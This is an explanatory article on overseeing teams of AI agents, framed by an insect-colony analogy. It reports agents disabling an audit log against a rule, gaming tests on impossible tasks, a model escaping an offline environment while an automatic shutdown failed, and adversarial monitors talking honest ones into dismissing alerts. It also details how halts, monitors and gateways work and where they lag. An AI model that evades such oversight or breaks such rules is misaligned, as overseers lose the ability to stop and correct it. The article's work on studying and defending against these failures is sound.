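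#### Why teams missed the problem

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to **diffusion of responsibility**, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1960s, when John Darley and Bibb Latané found that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency if others are present.

Another model read the transcripts of each run and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. A programmer responsible for one module might never run the whole program, or might see the harm and leave it unfixed because it was outside their assigned part.

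The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team remained after they accounted for these three behaviours. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across all five models:

| Arrangement | Advantage over the basic team | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
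| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Testing, noticing and fixing account for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't control which runs included a test. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each program's results, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

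#### What helped and what didn't

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even when the prompt told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole program. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but not reliably elsewhere. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole program's safety also failed, and so did telling them to report concerns to the manager.

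In the best remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and named one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. On the recommender task, teams came within a few points of single agents with every model except Opus 4.6, where they still fell eight points short. The two changes seem to work differently. The lead made it more likely that someone would test and repair the program. The document hardly affected this, but it probably made each programmer more cautious.

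Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful requests such as getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams that had an independent ethics lead scored better on ethics than a single agent, and adding a safety document helped further. Most other models had smaller gaps to begin with. All the models in the study came from Anthropic. The target throughout was the choice a single agent would make, which isn't necessarily the right one.

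The insect principle fails here because AI instances treat their work differently from insects. A worker bee responds to a problem when she meets it, and she has no assignment that would make it another bee's job. Developers train instances to follow instructions closely and stay within their task, which is normally a safety feature. In a team, this training can mean that no instance deals with a danger that every instance could see.

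A safety lead that runs on the same weights as the programmers may overlook what they overlook. Any safety lead is also a single point of failure, which a colony without a leader avoids. The coordinator that emerged in July shows that an influential instance can direct others towards the wrong aim. A named person should therefore be answerable for what the lead approves, and the lead should be able to reach that person, because in July some agents that considered alerting a human saw no way to do it.

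### Being able to interrupt

Insect colonies can lose members without changing what they do. If a few ants disappear from a busy trail, others renew the scent. This robustness helps a colony, but it makes a collective of AI instances harder for an overseer to correct, because several instances may hold the same idea and several messages may repeat it.

#### Why deleting one message may not help

Chidichimo's method measures how much an agent's decision depends on each message it has read. The support for an action, h, is the base-2 logarithm of the odds that the agent takes it, limited to values between 0 and 4. A score of 0 means that the odds are even or worse, and 4 means they are at least 16 to 1. For a set of messages M and one message i,

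necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

Suppose two agents each report that maintenance has begun and that the security log can be switched off. Support is 4 if the deciding agent reads either report or both, and 0 if it reads neither. Each report has a necessity of 4 − 4 = 0 and a sufficiency of 4 − 0 = 4. Deleting one report leaves support at 4 because the other is sufficient, so an overseer who sees no change might wrongly conclude that the deleted report was harmless. Support falls to 0 only if the overseer deletes both.

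The method shortlists up to eight messages and tests every combination of them, at most 256, to find the smallest set whose removal ends the support. Chidichimo tried it on 1,670 artificial conversations that led an agent to break a rule. The agent broke the rule 93% of the time when it read the full conversation, 45% when the single most necessary message was removed, and 6% when the set chosen by the method was removed. When three messages each made the same case, removing only the most necessary one left the violation rate at 99%.

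Repetition was also common when agents wrote their own messages. In a simulated software project with a rule that the audit log must stay on, agents switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Of the 485 violations that Chidichimo could analyse, 61% depended on repeated support and 5% on messages that worked only in combination. Removing the chosen messages cut violations from 98% to 9% and raised the share of correct decisions about the software's release from 20% to 79%.

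The method doesn't determine whether an action is wrong. In recorded games of *Among Us*, where players try to vote out hidden impostors, it made agents abandon correct votes as well as mistaken ones. Votes against actual impostors fell from 92% to 54%. The method also worked less well in longer conversations. The longest in the study had 500 messages, while there were more than 70,000 messages and files on the board in July.

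Other AI models can do part of the oversight. GPT-6 Astra read the conversations about the audit log and listed every message that supported the violation. Deleting those messages reduced violations just as much. This removed twice as many messages but restored correct decisions more often (89% compared with 79%). An overseer needs to know both whether a conversation is leading towards a forbidden action and whether the agent will act. In another test, models of this kind were much better at judging the first, while the deciding agent's own probabilities were much better at predicting the second.

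#### Stopping the whole group

Deleting messages takes time, so an overseer also needs a way to stop everything first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes an approach that combines alignment, closed test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job.

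*OpenAI部署AI“控制室”*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), explains how this works. A monitoring model reads the working model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to the central system. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers that run the model check whether the job still has permission and reject the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because those computers briefly store recent permissions. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers reject all such requests by default.

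In July, agents posted to the main board about once every seven seconds on average, so a halt within 35 seconds would have allowed about five more messages. Detecting a problem and deciding to halt usually take far longer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* describes an incident on September 20, when a research model contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. An alert appeared within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A working 35-second halt, ordered when the person acknowledged the alert, would have ended the run within about 19 minutes. Such a halt would not have helped on June 27, when OpenAI's staff saw the agents' earlier message board and chose to let the test continue.

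Constant monitoring takes a lot of compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives that figure for the checks OpenAI introduced after July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, starting with probes of a model's internal activity, continuing with AI reviewers and investigators, and ending with a human response.

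The overseer also has to know which jobs belong to the collective. The attack in July involved about 700 agents, and if one had been stopped, the rest would still have had its notes. An instance that restarts may read the same shared files and carry on with the same plan, unlike a bee that stops dancing, which returns to the pool of uncommitted scouts. In July, agents replaced a deleted message board within days. Before restarting halted agents, an overseer should therefore examine and clean their shared memory and remove whatever led them astray, such as a task they can't complete.

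#### A thousand agents behind one gateway

A collective is easier to interrupt if its designers decide in advance how its members can communicate. In the experiment described by Martin, each of the 1,000 agents worked on its own virtual machine, which had no internet access and could connect only to a gateway. The gateway handled the agent's requests to the model, the shared code and the shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor separately reviewed all the team's actions. Anthropic combined these controls because it considers no single layer sufficient.

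This arrangement gives an overseer one place to watch and stop the exchange of messages. OpenAI had no such place in July because it hadn't meant its agents to communicate at all. Checking each action separately still isn't enough, because messages that look harmless on their own can together lead to a violation, as in many of Chidichimo's conversations. A monitor also needs to read them as a group.

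The experiment wasn't a hard test of these controls, and Anthropic calls it a toy experiment. The team had a clear goal that it could reach, since an earlier group of agents had already written a computer-checked proof of the theorem, and a program could verify every step. The software also reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going. Such persistence is useful when a task is possible, but in July it led agents with impossible tasks to look for a way around the test.

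### Instances can argue, and scouts cannot

Critics of the analogy can point out that a scout bee's recruits inspect the site for themselves, and that she has little to gain from misleading them because the whole swarm will live in the home it chooses. But instances can have conflicting assignments, invent evidence and explain convincingly why a rule doesn't apply. This difference affects all four tasks. A quorum that protects a colony from honest mistakes may offer much less protection from a persuasive member.

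Magistrali and Shani measured the effect of arguments as well as votes. In one experiment, 3 of the 12 monitors were adversaries that presented themselves as senior experts and gave a reason every time they dismissed the alert. The attack made honest agents dismiss the alert 21 percentage points more often when they couldn't read one another's reasons, but had almost no effect when they could. Open discussion among honest agents can therefore counter persuasive adversaries.

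Sharing reasons can also do harm. In a second experiment, with a different alert and six adversaries, honest agents that shared their reasons again responded less to the attack, but they had already been dismissing the alert more often before the attack began. On average, these groups took 39 fewer rounds than groups that saw random words of the same length to reach the point where at least three quarters of the honest agents kept dismissing the alert. An overseer who measured only the change caused by the attack would have concluded that sharing reasons worked.

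Because copies share blind spots, an argument that convinces one is likely to convince the others, and they may all lack the fact that would refute it. Scouts also judge badly, but each makes her own visit, so their errors are more likely to cancel out. The copies' shared blind spots are a reason to include people, other models and direct measurements among the checks, even though different models also share many errors.

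Unlike a biologist studying an ant colony, an overseer can also save a group of instances, restart it from the same point and change a single message. Magistrali and Shani did this when they continued the same groups once with adversaries and once without, which let them separate the effect of the attack from what the groups would have done anyway. OpenAI has likewise rerun situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.
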